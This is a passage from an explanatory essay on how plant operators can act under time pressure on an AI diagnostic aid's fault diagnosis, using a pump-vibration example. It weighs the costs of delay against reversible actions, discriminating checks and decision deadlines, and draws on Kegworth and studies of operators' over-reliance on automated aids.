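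This approach works when the same action suits every likely cause. It helps less when one symptom can call for opposite actions. If a pump vibrates because of a bad bearing, the operator should switch pumps, but if the cause is a clogged inlet, switching could shut down the plant. The approach can also leave the fault in place, so the problem may return. Nuclear plants still need a diagnosis for less severe disturbances. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) points out that large plants have so many procedures for abnormal conditions that choosing the correct one is difficult, particularly under time pressure.

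The three views mostly suit different moments. Treating symptoms is best in the first minute, when the responder knows least. If that gains enough time, the responder can check the diagnosis. Deferring to the AI makes most sense when there is no time left to check and the AI has a good record on this kind of fault.

### A usable order of action

The operator could first slow the pump by a fifth, provided the plant can manage with less cooling water for a while. Running slower reduces the load on a damaged bearing, the shaking from misaligned shafts and the tendency to cavitate. If the sensor is broken, the plant loses only a little cooling for a few minutes. Slowing the pump also lowers c in the rule. If each minute of delay costs $200 instead of $1,000, a five-minute check costs $1,000 and the threshold rises from 95 to 99 per cent, so the operator can check a diagnosis that would otherwise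 have needed immediate action.

Slowing the pump also changes its vibration signal, so the operator should save a recording before touching the speed control.

Next, the operator should prefer steps that are easy to undo, because they lower L. Starting the standby pump while the first one idles, ready to take the load back, might reduce the loss from a wrong diagnosis from $100,000 to $20,000. With a check that costs $1,000, the threshold drops back to 95 per cent. Throttling back an engine is also easy to undo, but shutting it down may not be. At Kegworth the crew tried to restart the right engine less than a minute before the crash, when the aircraft was outside the conditions in which airflow alone could turn the engine.

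There is usually time for one good check, so it should be the one that best distinguishes between the remaining causes that call for different actions. If a pump might have a bearing defect, misalignment or a clogged inlet, the check should test for the clogged inlet, because the other two both justify switching pumps and can be told apart later. Reading the inlet pressure may be enough. Somebody else should take phone calls during the check, because complex interruptions impaired diagnosis on the nuclear simulator.

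Before the check starts, the operator should set a deadline for the decision and settle what to do if the check gives no clear answer by then. If the protective system will stop the pump in 12 minutes and switching takes 3, the operator has to decide by minute 9, and a deadline of minute 8 leaves a small margin. Cho and Lee's diagnostic display shows the time left before an automatic shutdown, along with ranked candidate causes, the reasons for them and a warning about suspect signals. They have built the display but report no test of it with operators. A countdown could backfire, since on-screen timers made people in the puzzle experiment copy more bad advice.

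Finally, the operator should write down or say aloud what will happen if the diagnosis is right, and on which instrument.

| Step | Support from experiments | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| Take steps that are safe under every candidate cause | None found | Symptom-based nuclear procedures |
| Prefer steps that are easy to undo | None found | The arithmetic of the rule, Kegworth |
| Make one discriminating check | Indirect: in AutoCAMS, people who had seen the aid fail checked more and made fewer errors | The mathematics of choosing measurements, Kegworth |
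| Keep interruptions away from the check | Direct but preliminary: Pan and colleagues, on simulated plant faults | Kegworth |
| Set a time to decide | None found, and visible timers increased over-reliance in Swaroop and colleagues' puzzles | The arithmetic of the rule |
| Watch for the predicted response | None found | Kegworth |

None of these experiments tested the whole sequence, so a plant that adopts it should try it in drills and time each step.

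The predicted response must be one that would not occur if the diagnosis were wrong. After the switch, vibration on the first pump will fall whatever the cause, because the pump is doing less work, so the operator should watch the standby pump. If the bearing was at fault, vibration on the standby pump should settle near its normal 2 millimetres per second. If the inlet is clogged, the standby pump will soon start to shake too, and the operator should return the load to the first pump, reduce the flow and send someone to look at the strainer.
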